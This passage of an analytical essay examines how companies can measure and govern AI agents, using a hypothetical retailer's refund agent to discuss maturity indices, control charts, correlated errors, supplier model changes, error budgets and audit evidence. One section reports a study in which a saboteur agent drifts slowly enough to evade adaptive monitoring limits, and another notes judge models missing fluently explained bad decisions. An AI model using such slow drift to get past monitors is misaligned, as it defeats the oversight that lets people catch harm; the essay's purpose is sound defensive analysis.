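An organisation is at Level 0 if its index is below 0.25. Level 1 starts at 0.25, Level 2 at 0.50 and Level 3 at 0.75, while Level 4 requires a perfect 1.00. Applying the same weights to the retailer's seven ratings gives 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 3.57, or about 2.0. The rules differ most in which improvements they reward:

| The retailer's ratings | Average | Minimum | CASE weights |
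|---|---|---|---|
| Six 4s, and 1 for stopping agents | 3.6 | 1 | 2.0 |
| The same, with one of the 4s raised to 5 | 3.7 | 1 | 2.1 |
| The same, with stopping agents raised to 2 | 3.7 | 2 | 2.7 |
| All seven at 1 | 1.0 | 1 | 1.0 |

With the average, better logs raise the retailer's score as much as a better off switch does. With the minimum, only a better switch raises the score, but the retailer gets the same score as a company that fails at everything. The CASE weights address both problems fairly well, although the 0.6 was chosen rather than measured and the formula still includes an average.

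The framework's authors also considered the geometric mean, which multiplies the scores together and takes a root. On their scale, a zero on any layer makes the result zero. Without a zero, the geometric mean can be more lenient than their index. For example, layer scores of 0.75, 0.25, 0.50 and 0.75 give a geometric mean of about 0.51 but an index of 0.375. On the retailer's scale, which starts at 1, the geometric mean is 3.3, only slightly lower than the ordinary average. A rule that seems strict in one model can therefore be lenient in another that numbers its levels differently.

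How much the weakest area should count depends on whether other controls can compensate for it. A $200 ceiling in the payment software limits the damage from careless reviewers, so strength in one partly makes up for weakness in the other. CASE defends its weighting with a study of 62 documented failures of AI agents, 51 of which involved more than one layer. But it traces 52 of the 62 mainly to the control of a single agent, on the grounds that a well-designed control there would have prevented the failure. In those cases, strength in one layer would have been enough despite weaknesses elsewhere, which supports allowing some compensation. A strict minimum makes more sense for controls that have no substitute, which may include the off switch once an agent is misbehaving in a way that nobody foresaw.

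### Thirty-five deployments at Level 0

*The CASE Framework* applies its index to 35 agent deployments that companies had described publicly, using case studies, engineering blogs, conference talks and job advertisements. All 35 were at Level 0. The highest index was 0.125, half of what Level 1 requires. Twenty-eight deployments had identical scores, 0 for managing interactions between agents and 0.25 for each of the other three layers. Those four scores average 0.1875 and the lowest is 0, so the index is 0.4 × 0.1875, or 0.075.

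None of the deployments showed any mechanism for managing interactions. Under this formula, a deployment with a zero on one layer gets an index of at most 0.30, near the bottom of Level 1, even with perfect scores on the other three. This is a problem for the firm with a single handbook agent, which has no interactions to manage. The procedure scores all four layers, so the firm would be at Level 0 even if it earned 0.75 on each of the others. Some of the 35 may be in the same position, because the authors describe them as "multi-agent or tool-using systems", and a system can use tools with only one agent.

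The evidence probably contributes more to the crowding than the weighting does. A plain average with the same thresholds would still have put the 28 identical deployments at Level 0. The authors scored only what companies had published and counted missing evidence as a missing capability. A company that writes about its new customer service agent is unlikely to explain how it tests for errors that spread from one agent to another, even if it runs such tests.

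Their reasonable reply is that none of the 22 software tools they examined for running agents fully supported the management of interactions, and only three did so in part. If companies cannot buy such controls, most probably do not have them, though a large technology company could build its own. They add that 30 of the 35 could reach Level 1 with a modest start on interactions, such as a register of how the agents are connected and one measure of how they behave as a group.

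They also point out that the index still ranks deployments within Level 0. It does, but 28 of the 35 are tied.

The CASE levels can still be useful as a standard even if all 35 companies in the sample get the lowest grade, Level 0. But on this evidence, they mainly show that none of the companies had published any controls on how its agents interact. A buyer could not use the levels to choose between two of these companies, and a company could improve a good deal from one year to the next without leaving Level 0.

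### What a fixed sequence is good for

The best case for staging is practical. Paulk and colleagues observed that engineers and managers often know their problems in great detail but disagree about which to fix first. A staged model settles this with a short list of what to do next. It also requires work that people would rather avoid. Technical staff tend to find an engineering process easier to define than a management process, and all five organisations in de Bruin's study neglected measures and standards. Without a staged model, a team that enjoys building dashboards for its agents may never rehearse a shutdown.

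Nolan's model stayed in use despite criticism, perhaps because a sequence of stages can be good advice for many organisations even if not all of them follow it. Watkins notes in *Analysing Stages of IT Development* that many people found the model useful and based their own models on it. Even King and Kraemer thought it an insightful way to organise one's thinking. People may also have kept using it because they had no alternative, since one explanation Watkins cites is that it was the only explicit model of how an organisation's computing function develops over time.

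Buyers also have reason to like levels, because a company choosing among 30 suppliers does not want to study 30 profiles with seven ratings each. CASE keeps a single number and a set of levels partly because practitioners already know the pattern from older models.

Tying safeguards to permissions can meet much of this demand. Managers can use it to decide what to do next, which is to supply the missing control for whichever agent could do the most damage without it. It can also give a buyer or a board one number, the count of agents whose permissions exceed their controls. If the retailer has 60 agents and three of them can pay out money without a tested off switch, the count is at least three, and it should be zero. That is harder to misread than an average of 3.6. However, the count leaves out any agent missing from the company's register.

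## Whether Level 4 statistics work on stochastic agents

A board can count the agents that lack an off switch, but much of the other information it wants about an agent is a rate, such as how often it wrongly pays a refund. In the CMM, rates belong to Level 4, where an organisation acts when a measured result falls outside set limits.

The objection to using Level 4 for agents is that it presupposes a repeatable process, but an agent may handle the same complaint differently each time. On this view, the retailer has no process to measure, so it could not honestly claim Level 4, or even Level 3, which requires a standard process.

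But people vary too. Two clerks with the same refund policy will disagree about some complaints, and one clerk may decide differently from one day to the next. Paulk and colleagues wrote Level 4 with such variation in mind. They distinguished common causes of variation, which are always present, from special causes, which are exceptional, such as a new form that confuses everybody. At Level 4 an organisation finds and deals with special causes. At Level 5 it changes the process itself to reduce the waste that common causes produce. Both levels require the pattern of variation to hold steady, so that last month's results are a guide to this month's, but they don't require any two runs to be alike.

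An agent suits these methods better than a software project does in one respect, because it repeats similar work more often. Paulk and colleagues admitted that software work, unlike manufacturing, is not mostly replication. A contractor may finish only a few comparable projects in a year, while the retailer's agent might decide 1,000 refund claims a day.

### How much agents vary

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measured the variation directly in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. They tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had released between March 2024 and May 2026, and ran each task five times. They used two sets of tasks, one with 165 general tasks, such as finding facts on the web, and one with 26 airline customer-service tasks, in which the agent changes bookings and issues refunds. Where they could, they switched off the deliberate randomness in how a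 model picks its next word. Results still differed between runs because of factors such as rounding and how many other requests the server was handling.

The consistency score for each task is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. An agent that always succeeds scores 1, and so does one that always fails. Four successes in five runs score 0.36, and three score 0.04. Consistency was low for every model, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Overall reliability also covers robustness to faults and rewording, and how well an agent's confidence matches its results. It improved only slightly over two years of releases, with moderate gains in customer service and almost none on the general tasks. Companies have released newer models since, and 26 tasks is a small sample.

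Agents with the same average success rate can differ greatly in consistency. If an agent succeeds 90% of the time and each run is an independent draw, its chance of succeeding eight times in a row is 0.9⁸, or 43%. A second agent could also average 90% by always solving nine tasks in ten and never solving the tenth, and would then pass all eight runs on 90% of the tasks. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) therefore sorts tasks into those an agent solves every time, sometimes or never. The retailer should prefer the second agent, because staff can handle the kind of claim that the agent always fails.

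Agents also vary in how they reach a result. In *One Step at a Time*, Schabert and Peters (2026) tested four models on written procedures from 13 business domains, in 15,475 trials. When the smallest model had the whole procedure in its instructions, it used an average of 20 different sequences of tool calls per domain, and 44 in one domain. Each trial was a different case, so some of this variation comes from legitimate branches in the procedures rather than randomness. More worryingly, in a domain that involves checking business customers, each model reached 31% to 49% of its correct answers without the prescribed checks. A company that counted only wrong answers would record these as successes.

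Schabert and Peters then had a server release the procedure one step at a time. The share of trials in which a model called at least half the expected tools rose from between 76% and 95%, depending on the model, to between 95% and 99%. Correct answers reached without following the procedure fell from 2.1–4.5% of all trials to 0.2–0.3%. However, the three more capable models lost 2.5 to 4.7 percentage points of accuracy. The improvement also depends on the lenient threshold, since two of the models became slightly less likely to call every expected tool. So a company can have something like a Level 3 standard process for its agents, but partly by having software control the order of their steps, as a script would.

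### A control chart for refund claims

Statistical process control is the use of measured variation to tell whether a process is stable or has changed. Its basic tool is the control chart, which plots a result over time between two limits. Suppose the retailer's agent gets 2% of its 1,000 daily claims wrong, counting unfair refusals as well as undeserved refunds. The rate will move about from day to day. If each claim is an independent draw, the standard deviation of the daily rate is

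√(0.02 × 0.98 ÷ 1,000) ≈ 0.0044, or 0.44 percentage points.

The usual limits lie three standard deviations either side of the average, here at about 0.7% and 3.3%. A stable process should stay inside them 99.73% of the time (*Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, 2025). A daily chart would therefore raise a false alarm about once a year.

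Much of the chart's value is that managers can use it to see when they don't need to act. If the agent makes 15 errors on Monday and 28 on Tuesday, they don't need to investigate the increase, but if it makes 40 on Wednesday, they should look for a special cause.

Small changes take longer to find. Suppose an update to the AI model raises the error rate to 2.5%, which means 25 errors a day instead of 20. An alarm requires at least 34 errors in a day, which happens only about one day in 21. The chart will therefore take about three weeks on average to signal the change, and the agent will have made about 100 extra errors by then.

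A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart is faster because it adds up small deviations instead of testing each day separately. With a similar rate of false alarms, it would signal the same change in a little over a week. *Adaptive CUSUM Chart for Real-Time Monitoring of Bivariate Event Data* (2025) reports that, in escalator maintenance data, a CUSUM chart had enough evidence for an alarm by the 16th observation, while an ordinary chart never signalled. The retailer should probably use both, since the ordinary chart catches sudden large jumps well.

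Both charts work only if somebody knows which decisions were wrong. If staff check a random 100 claims a day instead of all 1,000, the upper limit rises to about 6.2%, and the ordinary chart takes more than two months on average to signal the same change. Another AI model could judge every decision, but it would make mistakes too. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) concludes that a judge model's error rates can depend on the records it reads, so a company cannot in general assume that rates measured on one agent apply to another.

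The judge's mistakes can make a chart show improvement when the error rate has risen. Suppose the judge wrongly flags 1% of good decisions and misses 20% of bad ones. With a true error rate of 2%, the chart shows about 2.6%. Now the retailer changes the model, the true rate rises to 2.5%, and the new model explains its bad decisions so fluently that the judge misses 40% of them. The chart then shows about 2.5%, a slight improvement. Staff therefore have to keep checking a random sample of decisions themselves, especially after a change of model.

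### Copies that fail together

The limits were calculated as if the 1,000 claims were independent draws. If a hundred clerks misunderstand a policy, they will do so in different ways, and some of their errors will cancel out in the daily total. But one model handles all 1,000 claims. If a kettle recall brings in 200 complaints on one day and the agent misreads the recall notice, it may get all 200 wrong.

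Even a slight tendency for cases to fail together makes the daily error rate much more variable. If the correlation between errors in any two of a day's cases is ρ, the variance of the daily error rate grows by a factor of 1 + (n − 1)ρ, where n is the number of cases. A correlation of 0.01 is too small to notice by comparing individual claims, but with 1,000 cases it makes the factor 10.99. The standard deviation grows by the square root of that factor, about 3.3, and rises from 0.44 to about 1.5 percentage points.

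If the retailer keeps its original limits, it will now get a false alarm on about a third of ordinary days, and staff will soon learn to ignore the chart. If it widens the limits to match, the upper limit rises to about 6.4%. The rise from 2% to 2.5% is then only a third of a standard deviation, and a daily chart is very unlikely to detect it promptly.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 forecasting questions and found that their errors had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82. Errors from copies of a single model should be at least as strongly correlated. But *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) points out that two models may agree simply because both get easy questions right and hard ones wrong, with no deeper dependence between them. That caveat matters for anyone using a second company's model to check the first. It matters less for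 the chart, since a day with many hard claims will produce a cluster of errors whatever the reason for the correlation.

*Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* (Xie, 2026) points to another source of dependence. It argues that statisticians should treat a deployed model's outputs as a linked sequence, because earlier answers, retrieved documents and users' reactions all shape later outputs. If the refund agent uses its past decisions as precedents, one bad decision can lead to a run of bad refunds.

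The retailer can fix much of this. It can compare how much the error rate actually varies from day to day with the 0.44 points that independence predicts, and set its limits from the actual variation. It can also chart recalls or product types separately. Even then, its charts will be less sensitive than they would have been with 1,000 independent cases.

### Models that change under the company

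A control chart compares a process today with a period when it was known to be normal. That comparison fails if the earlier process no longer exists. A company that rents its AI model may not hear that the supplier has changed it. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) lists possible changes, including further training, compression to save computing costs and new standing instructions.

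Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) looked for such changes in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*. Every hour for more than four months, they sent the letter "x" to 189 endpoints at 10 suppliers (an endpoint is the connection through which customers use a hosted model). They asked for one token, which is a word or part of one, and the probabilities the model had given to the most likely tokens. Those probabilities vary from hour to hour, so the researchers compared averages over successive days and flagged only very large shifts. In laboratory tests, their method could detect a single step of extra training. At the prices they used, monitoring one endpoint would cost about 14 cents a year.

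The researchers found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. Of these, 34 affected models whose weights are public, where customers might expect the most stability. None were on OpenAI's 19 endpoints, so the risk depends a good deal on the supplier. When the researchers asked about some of the changes, two suppliers said they could not share details, and one added that it makes changes regularly. The method cannot show whether a new model or new hardware caused a change, and a shift in the probabilities it tracks need not alter any refund decision. It also works only where a supplier reveals those probabilities, and on one large marketplace only 23% of working endpoints did.

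Companies also change models on purpose. Two of the models that Rabanser and colleagues tested, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7, came out less than five months apart. If the retailer adopts each new release, it has to rebuild its baseline each time. Rebuilding takes weeks. After 20 days at 1,000 independent claims a day, the retailer would know the new error rate to within about 0.2 percentage points.

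### Fraudsters and unequal errors

Factory statistics assume that nobody is trying to make the machine fail. Customers who want undeserved refunds will try different stories on the agent, keep the ones that work and perhaps post them online. If hundreds of people copy a successful story on the same day, the chart will signal at once. A patient fraudster is harder to catch, because five false claims a day at the $200 ceiling would look exactly like the rise from 2% to 2.5%. Those claims would cost the retailer about $21,000 in the three weeks before the ordinary chart is likely to signal.

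The chart also gives every error the same weight. It counts one error when an agent refuses a $10 refund to an angry customer, one when an agent pays $200 to a thief, and one when an agent reveals a customer's address to a violent former partner. Charting dollars instead of errors would help with the first two, but the retailer could not put a sensible price on the third, and including it in an average would hide it. Rabanser and colleagues left safety out of their overall reliability score for this reason, giving the example of an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm in the remaining 1%.

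### A trial of control charts on agents

Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026) tried control charts on simulated groups of agents in *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems*. In their main experiments, five agents built on a small OpenAI model exchanged answers to 50 questions. Forty of the questions had fixed answers, while the other 10 had answers that changed over time, as with questions about the weather. An agent could keep up with those changes only by asking the others and remembering what they told it. The researchers charted how far the group's behaviour had moved, rather than its errors, by reducing all its answers at each step to one number.

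The researchers first set fixed limits using steps 100 to 300 of the simulation. As the agents kept learning, the group drifted outside these limits and set off repeated alarms, although nothing was wrong. The researchers then recalculated the limits at every step from the previous 200 steps. These adaptive limits moved with the group, and the false alarms largely stopped.

Helm and colleagues then added a saboteur, an agent that behaved normally until step 400 and then began to answer with a meaningless phrase, eventually 75% of the time. When it made the switch over 10 steps, the chart signalled clearly. When it took 800 steps, the adaptive limits moved with the change, the group stayed mostly inside them, and the other agents' accuracy slowly fell and stayed low. They proved that for any adaptive chart of this type, a slow enough saboteur can evade it while still shifting the group's behaviour.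 They conjecture that any monitor must trade off flagging honest learning against missing slow sabotage.

The trial was limited because the researchers calculated the charted number using data from the whole simulation, which a company watching its agents live would not have. They also replaced the language model with a simpler stand-in when they repeated the experiment hundreds of times. But the most useful result for the retailer may be one from the start of the study. Agents that never updated their memories settled into perfectly steady behaviour, which a chart would have shown as a process under excellent control, while their accuracy on the changing questions fell to about 20%, no better than chance.

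A company should therefore not rely on adaptive limits alone. The retailer could keep one chart with adaptive limits to detect sudden changes, and a second that compares the agent's decisions on a fixed set of claims with answers staff agreed in advance. A saboteur working slowly could evade the first chart but would have more trouble evading the second, provided staff update the answers when the policy changes.

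### Harms too rare to chart

A chart cannot track a type of failure that has not yet occurred. Suppose the retailer tests its agent 3,000 times and it never reveals one customer's details to another. If the true probability of such a failure is p, the chance of 3,000 clean runs is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when p is about 0.1%. The test therefore gives a 95% upper confidence bound of about one failure in 1,000. At that rate, 100,000 actions would produce about 100 failures.

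To bring the bound down to one in 100,000, the retailer would need about 300,000 clean runs in a row. At 1,000 claims a day that would take 300 days, and the retailer would probably change the model in that time and have to start again. It could test faster in a simulation, but then the bound would apply only to situations the testers thought of. The runs must also be independent, so 3,000 variations on a dozen scenarios are much weaker evidence than 3,000 different scenarios.

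Other industries set targets too strict to verify by counting failures. Rabanser and colleagues note that American aviation regulators aim for no more than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. Nobody could fly an aircraft long enough to confirm that rate, so engineers have to argue from the design, by showing that no single fault can bring the aircraft down.

### Replacing the fixed baseline

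The most direct way to deal with a changing model is to test again after each change. The retailer could replay past claims through the old model and the new one, with payments switched off. If it used a separate set of claims for each model, it would need about 14,000 per model, or two weeks' worth, to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the error rate from 2% to 2.5%. Running the same claims through both models would take fewer, because only the claims on which the models differ help to compare them. If the new model made new errors on 1% of the claims and corrected the old model's errors on 0.5%, about 4,700 claims would be enough. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* uses a paired test of this type, McNemar's test, to find tasks that an agent has started or stopped solving every time.

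*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026), a draft written for banks, makes re-testing part of the rating. Hsu is a former acting head of the US agency that supervises national banks. Each profile covers one agent in one configuration, including its model version, tools and credentials. It has an expiry date and a list of changes that cancel it earlier. These include switching to a new model that could alter the tested behaviour, giving the agent a more consequential type of action, and removing a critical control. Lesser changes require a partial re-test or none. The draft also mentions a stricter option, in which every profile lapses after a set number of days unless someone renews it. Ratings in *AgentStripes* also lapse.

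This suits agents much better than a three-year certificate, but it depends on the company knowing that something has changed. An unannounced update by a supplier would invalidate the profile without anyone noticing, unless the company also ran a check like Chauvin and colleagues' hourly test with the letter "x".

Between tests, the retailer can use an error budget. The idea comes from the engineers who keep large websites running, and *The CASE Framework* extends it to agents' decisions. The company decides how many errors it will tolerate in a period:

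Budget = (1 − target success rate) × number of decisions

With a target of 97.5% and 30,000 claims a month, the budget is 750 errors. An agent that gets 2% of claims wrong uses 600 of them and keeps its permissions. If the rate rises to 4%, the agent uses up the budget on the 19th day and may then only recommend refunds for staff to pay. The retailer could act sooner by tracking how quickly the agent uses its budget. For example, it might lower the refund ceiling from $200 to $50 if the agent uses half its budget in the first third of the month.

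An error budget works without a stable process because it only tracks whether the agent has made more mistakes than the company will accept. Exceeding that limit has a consequence that everyone agreed beforehand. Like the chart, the budget depends on finding the errors, and it gives managers a reason not to look very hard. It is also useless against a single disaster, since an agent that has used 3 of its 750 permitted errors may make the fourth by emailing the customer database to a stranger.

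For that kind of harm, the company needs limits that hold on every run. Hsu and colleagues want forbidden types of action to be "unavailable in software rather than prohibited by policy". If the refund agent has no tool that can send email outside the company, the chance that it emails the database does not depend on the model. Limits can also cap losses they don't prevent. With a ceiling of $200 per refund and 1,000 claims a day, the retailer could still lose $200,000 daily. If its refunds normally come to about $20,000 a day, a daily cap of $30,000 would reduce the worst case and rarely block normal refunds.

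Hsu and colleagues sort actions into 12 classes, largely by how easily somebody can reverse them. They class moving money as irreversible and placing a hold as partly reversible. The retailer could therefore have the agent grant refunds as pending credits that become final after a day, which would give monitoring time to work. They also add pass-or-fail conditions that an agent must meet however good its average is, and failing a safety condition blocks the profile altogether.

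Hard limits can fail. A wrong setting in the payment software would remove the limit for every agent that uses it. Hsu and colleagues warn about such faults on shared platforms, where one credential template that grants too much access can affect all the agents at once without appearing in any single agent's profile. But a limit in ordinary software behaves the same way each time, so a tester learns much more from trying to pay $201 and failing than from asking the agent to pay it and being refused.

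### The part of the objection that survives

Randomness alone does not rule out Level 4. For errors that are frequent, minor and easy to recognise, the retailer has more data than any software contractor had in 1993. It can use that data much as Paulk and colleagues intended, with wider limits to allow for shared faults. By charting its agents' errors properly, an organisation learns something about the agents that it could not learn from any set of policies.

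The stronger form of the objection is that the process isn't stable. Level 4 describes a company that has brought its process under control, but the retailer doesn't control the model, which is the most important part of its agent. The supplier will change the model and fraudsters will change their tactics while the retailer is collecting a baseline. A Level 4 rating for the refund process therefore applies only to one agent, with one model, over a particular period, and would mean very little if given to the whole company for three years.

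An assessor could instead grade how well the company regains control after a change of model. The assessor would review the last few changes to see how long the company took to notice each one, whether it restricted the agent in the meantime, and how soon it had a new baseline it could trust. These practices belong to the organisation and can continue when the model is replaced.

Measurement would also have to start before Level 4. Paulk and colleagues made it the focus of that level but regarded it as part of the lower levels too, and an agent that pays out money needs an error count from its first day. Charts can't show that an agent is incapable of rare and severe harms, so the company has to put limits in place before launch, when it has no statistics, rather than leave them to Level 4.

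## Whether assessors see governance or only documents

The retailer's $200 ceiling has to work from the agent's first day, so an assessor needs a way to tell whether it does. Assessors mostly receive documents. Some only describe a control and others are part of it, but a company can have plenty of both and the control can still fail.

### Four kinds of evidence for one control

Suppose the retailer requires a team leader to approve every refund above $200 before the agent pays it. An assessor could look for four kinds of evidence that this happens.

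The easiest evidence to find is a document that describes the control, such as a refund policy or a training slide. It shows that somebody wrote the rule down, and perhaps that staff have heard of it, but not whether the payment software has an approval step.

A delegation of authority is also a document, but it is part of the control. For example, a finance director might use one to let four named team leaders approve refunds of up to $1,000. None of them has that power until the director signs, and afterwards the company knows whom to ask about a bad approval. An assessor can check whether all four still work there and whether the payment software accepts approvals only from them.

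The assessor can also see the control operating. The records for October might list 6,000 refunds above $200, each with an approver's name and an approval time before the payment, so the assessor can tell that the approval step takes place. But if the typical approval took four seconds, the team leaders were probably not reading the claims.

Finally, somebody can test whether the control works. A tester tries to pay $250 without approval, splits the same refund into two payments of $125, and switches off the approval service to see whether payments stop or go through. The tester also adds 50 plainly wrong refunds to the queue. If the team leaders stop 41 of them, their estimated catch rate is 82%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 69% to 90%. The company could not have learned this from its policy or its approval log. Testing can reveal gaps even at organisations that know agents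 well, as it did in 2026 when outside evaluators tested one AI developer's system for monitoring its own agents.

| Evidence | Example | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A document that describes the control | The refund policy | Whether the approval step exists |
| A document that is part of the control | A signed delegation of authority to four team leaders | Whether they use their authority |
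| The control operating | October's approval records | Whether approvers catch mistakes |
| The control under test | 41 of 50 planted errors stopped | Whether it will still work next month |

Assessors still need the other evidence after a good test result. Two of the four team leaders might leave the week after the test, and unless somebody owns the approval process, nobody may notice that the other two can't keep up. But a company can often earn a level without any test. CMMI's evidence rules, for example, require artifacts and affirmations, and a company can supply both without anyone having tried to get a payment past the approvers.

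### Why policy and practice separate

In *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977), the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan explained why an organisation's formal rules and daily work so often differ. They argued that organisations adopt many policies, job titles and departments because regulators, customers and professional bodies expect them. An organisation would look negligent without them, so it adopts them even where they would get in the way of the work. It then keeps the rules separate from the work, which Meyer and Rowan called decoupling, and avoids inspecting too closely whether anyone follows the rules.

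This can happen without anyone lying. The retailer's managers could believe in human approval, adopt a policy because their insurer asks for one, and still leave four team leaders to approve 6,000 refunds a month on top of their other duties.

Michael Power, a professor of accounting, made a related argument about auditors in *The Audit Society* (1997). Auditing in Britain had spread from company accounts to other areas, including hospitals and universities. Auditors could rarely judge the work itself, such as the quality of a lecture, so they examined each organisation's system for controlling quality. Organisations learned to produce the records auditors needed, and an audit could then reassure people even though nobody had looked at the work. The retailer's approval log could become a record of this kind. If auditors want a reason beside every approval, the software can offer a drop-down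 menu, and team leaders can choose "within policy" 6,000 times without checking anything.

An assessor would also want to know when the tendency that Meyer, Rowan and Power describe is strongest. For *Firm Self-Regulation through International Certifiable Standards* (2006), Petra Christmann and Glen Taylor surveyed companies in China that held certificates for ISO 9000, a family of quality management standards. They distinguished substantive adoption, in which a company uses the required practices in its daily work, from symbolic adoption, in which it mostly does not. Although all the companies were certified, how seriously each followed the standard depended on what its customers preferred, how closely they monitored it, and whether it expected them to punish a failure. This is discouraging for the retailer's approval step, which its customers cannot see.

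If the payment software enforces the approval, staff can't skip it when they are busy, but they can still approve without reading.

### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate attests

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is the standard companies are most likely to cite as proof that they govern AI. It sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, roles, risk assessments and reviews by which an organisation directs its use of AI. An outside certification body first reviews the documents, then uses interviews and samples of records to check that the organisation does what the documents describe. A certificate normally lasts three years, with smaller audits in between.

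The certificate means that an auditor found the management system met the standard within a stated scope. It does not certify any particular agent or guarantee a particular error rate. The organisation makes many of the important choices itself. It assesses its own risks, decides which controls it needs, compares them with a list in the standard's annex, and explains in a "statement of applicability" why it has left out any controls on the list. A buyer should therefore ask for that statement as well as the certificate, and check that the scope includes the unit that runs the agents, as with a CMM level.

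An ISO/IEC 42001 audit can still find real faults. The standard requires an organisation to monitor its system, audit itself and correct problems, so a careful auditor who noticed the four-second approvals could object to them. But the auditor does not have to plant wrong refunds in the queue, and without that test the retailer may never learn how many its team leaders miss.

### A rating that records the strength of its evidence

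*AgentStripes*, which researchers at the Indian company Algen.AI released in October 2026, deals with this problem by recording how good a safeguard is separately from how the assessor knows. It grades one released version of an agent, so it could not give the retailer's board a grade for the company, but its treatment of evidence would work just as well for organisations.

The model covers 40 capabilities in 12 areas. One of them is that actions with real-world effects wait for a person's approval or have some other constraint that prevents serious harm. Assessors rate each capability 0 (absent), 1 (basic), 2 (adequate) or 3 (strong). The source of the evidence then determines a credit:

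| Source of the evidence | Credit |
|---|---|
| Documentation | 0.50 |
| Code or configuration | 0.70 |
| The developer's own test runs, checked for integrity | 0.85 |
| A published set of tests that anyone can re-run | 0.95 |
| The assessor's own tests, or tests by an independent third party | 1.00 |

A capability's score is its rating divided by 3, multiplied by the credit for its evidence. A strong approval step that appears only in the documentation scores 3/3 × 0.50 = 0.50, while an adequate one that the assessor can see in the code scores 2/3 × 0.70 ≈ 0.47. A strong description can therefore still score slightly higher than adequate code. The researchers acknowledge this and report the ratings and the evidence separately for that reason.

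A weighted average of these results, out of 100, gives an agent one "stripe" for every 12.5 points, up to seven. Three sets of minimum requirements can then limit the agent to fewer stripes than its score would earn. It gets none if it fails on any of four basics, such as documentation of its purpose. It gets at most one if an essential safeguard is less than adequate, and at most two unless actual runs have demonstrated its safety behaviours. The researchers justify this last rule with an example very like the retailer's, in which the approval step is in the code but a setting switches it off in production.

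The tests for approval are fairly strict. Testers must make the agent reach every tool that can do something consequential, sometimes while it is reading malicious instructions, and no action may go through without the approval or constraint claimed for the release. They repeat each scenario at least five times, which is too few to reveal a rare failure unless there are many varied scenarios. Even then, the tests show only that the agent waits for approval from a person, who might approve everything.

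Surprisingly, the scheme does not lower an agent's score for lacking an emergency stop, which is one of nine "emerging" capabilities that count only when they raise the score. A related capability, the ability to pause or stop a run from outside, counts normally, but no level requires it.

The researchers applied the model to 30 public collections of agent code. They ran none of the agents as evidence for these levels, so the model's rules, rather than any finding about the agents, limited each one to two stripes. Seventeen agents received one stripe, one received two, and the levels of the other 12 remained undecided.

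Half of the 30 had less than adequate control over consequential actions. Sometimes the safeguard existed but was off by default. LangGraph, a widely used framework for building agents, fell short on the essential safeguards only because developers have to switch on its human approval step. An assessor who read the documentation would find that step, even though it might not be switched on in a company's running agent.

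Documentation also helped agents meet the basic requirements. Of the 22 agents that met them, 20 relied on documentation alone for at least one basic capability. When the researchers recalculated the results using only evidence from code for everything except the agent's purpose, 12 levels changed, and the lowest possible level was zero for 21 of the 30 agents.

Nobody has yet shown that agents with more stripes cause fewer incidents. The researchers also set the thresholds by their own judgement and revised the rules after seeing results from the same 30 agents. Under the earlier rules, 26 would have had one stripe and four would have had two.

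### When assessors see different evidence

The 12 undecided levels were undecided because the judges saw only part of the evidence. The judges were AI models, three for each agent, and each received a length-limited selection of files, typically 11 out of more than 130. Whenever they could not rate a capability that a level depended on, the missing material was in the release but not in their selection.

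The researchers then checked whether the levels were repeatable. A new panel of judges rated all 30 agents again from the same files and gave 27 of them the same level. Another comparison covered 22 agents, using a different panel and, for most of the agents, a different selection of files. Only 11 of those levels matched.

Some agreement happens by chance, particularly when most agents get the same grade. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

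κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa measures how much two assessors agree beyond chance. If they agree on 80% of ratings and would have agreed on 60% by chance, kappa is (0.8 − 0.6) ÷ (1 − 0.6) = 0.5. Perfect agreement gives 1, and agreement no better than chance gives 0. For the AgentStripes levels, kappa was 0.79 when both panels saw the same files and 0.09 when they saw different ones. With different files, the individual ratings still matched fairly well where both panels gave one. But a panel that had not seen a crucial file abstained, and one abstention could change the whole level.

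Researchers have also measured how closely human assessors agree. During the 1990s, the developers of ISO/IEC 15504, the standard that grades one process at a time, ran trials in which assessors rated the same processes independently. El Emam (1998), in *Benchmarking Kappa for Software Process Assessment Reliability Studies*, collected the results for 70 processes from 19 projects in seven European organisations. The median kappa was 0.62, with the middle half of values between 0.44 and 0.78. Simon, El Emam and colleagues (1997), in *The Reliability of ISO/IEC PDTR 15504 Assessments*, reported 0.70 for the final capability levels, using a version of kappa that penalises large disagreements more heavily. Their data came from two assessors at one French drug company.

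Agreement was weaker on some processes than these averages suggest. *Assessor Agreement in Rating SPICE Processes*, a study from the same trials, found that agreement on six of 15 processes fell below the minimum the researchers had set. In three of the six, one assessor was consistently harsher or more lenient than the other.

The human and AI figures aren't directly comparable, because most of the human ones concern ratings of practices and the AI ones concern final levels. The AI judges also came from one family of models, so they may have agreed partly by making the same mistakes. But in both the human trials and the more favourable AgentStripes result, all the assessors saw the same evidence. The human assessors sat in the same interviews and read the same documents. El Emam explains that separate interviews would have cost much more, and that employees might have learned the "right"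 answers the first time. The trials therefore measured whether assessors judge the same evidence alike, not whether two complete assessments of a company would reach the same level.

Human assessors should cope better with missing evidence, because they can ask for it. The trial rules required them to, while the AI judges had to work with the evidence they were given. But a company's staff usually gather the documents for an appraisal, and judging by these results, their choices could matter more than the choice of assessor. The retailer's board should ask who selected the evidence. It would be better for the assessor to draw a random sample of refunds directly from the payment system.

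### Records that don't answer the question

Agents produce so many records that an assessor may assume the evidence is among them, even when it isn't. Solozobov (2026), in *Decision Evidence Maturity Model for Agentic AI*, uses the term "container fallacy" for treating the existence of a log, a signed permission or an audit trail as proof that it contains the answer to an auditor's question. For instance, a log of an agent's tool calls might show that the system allowed a $240 refund but not whether the payment software paid it once or twice.

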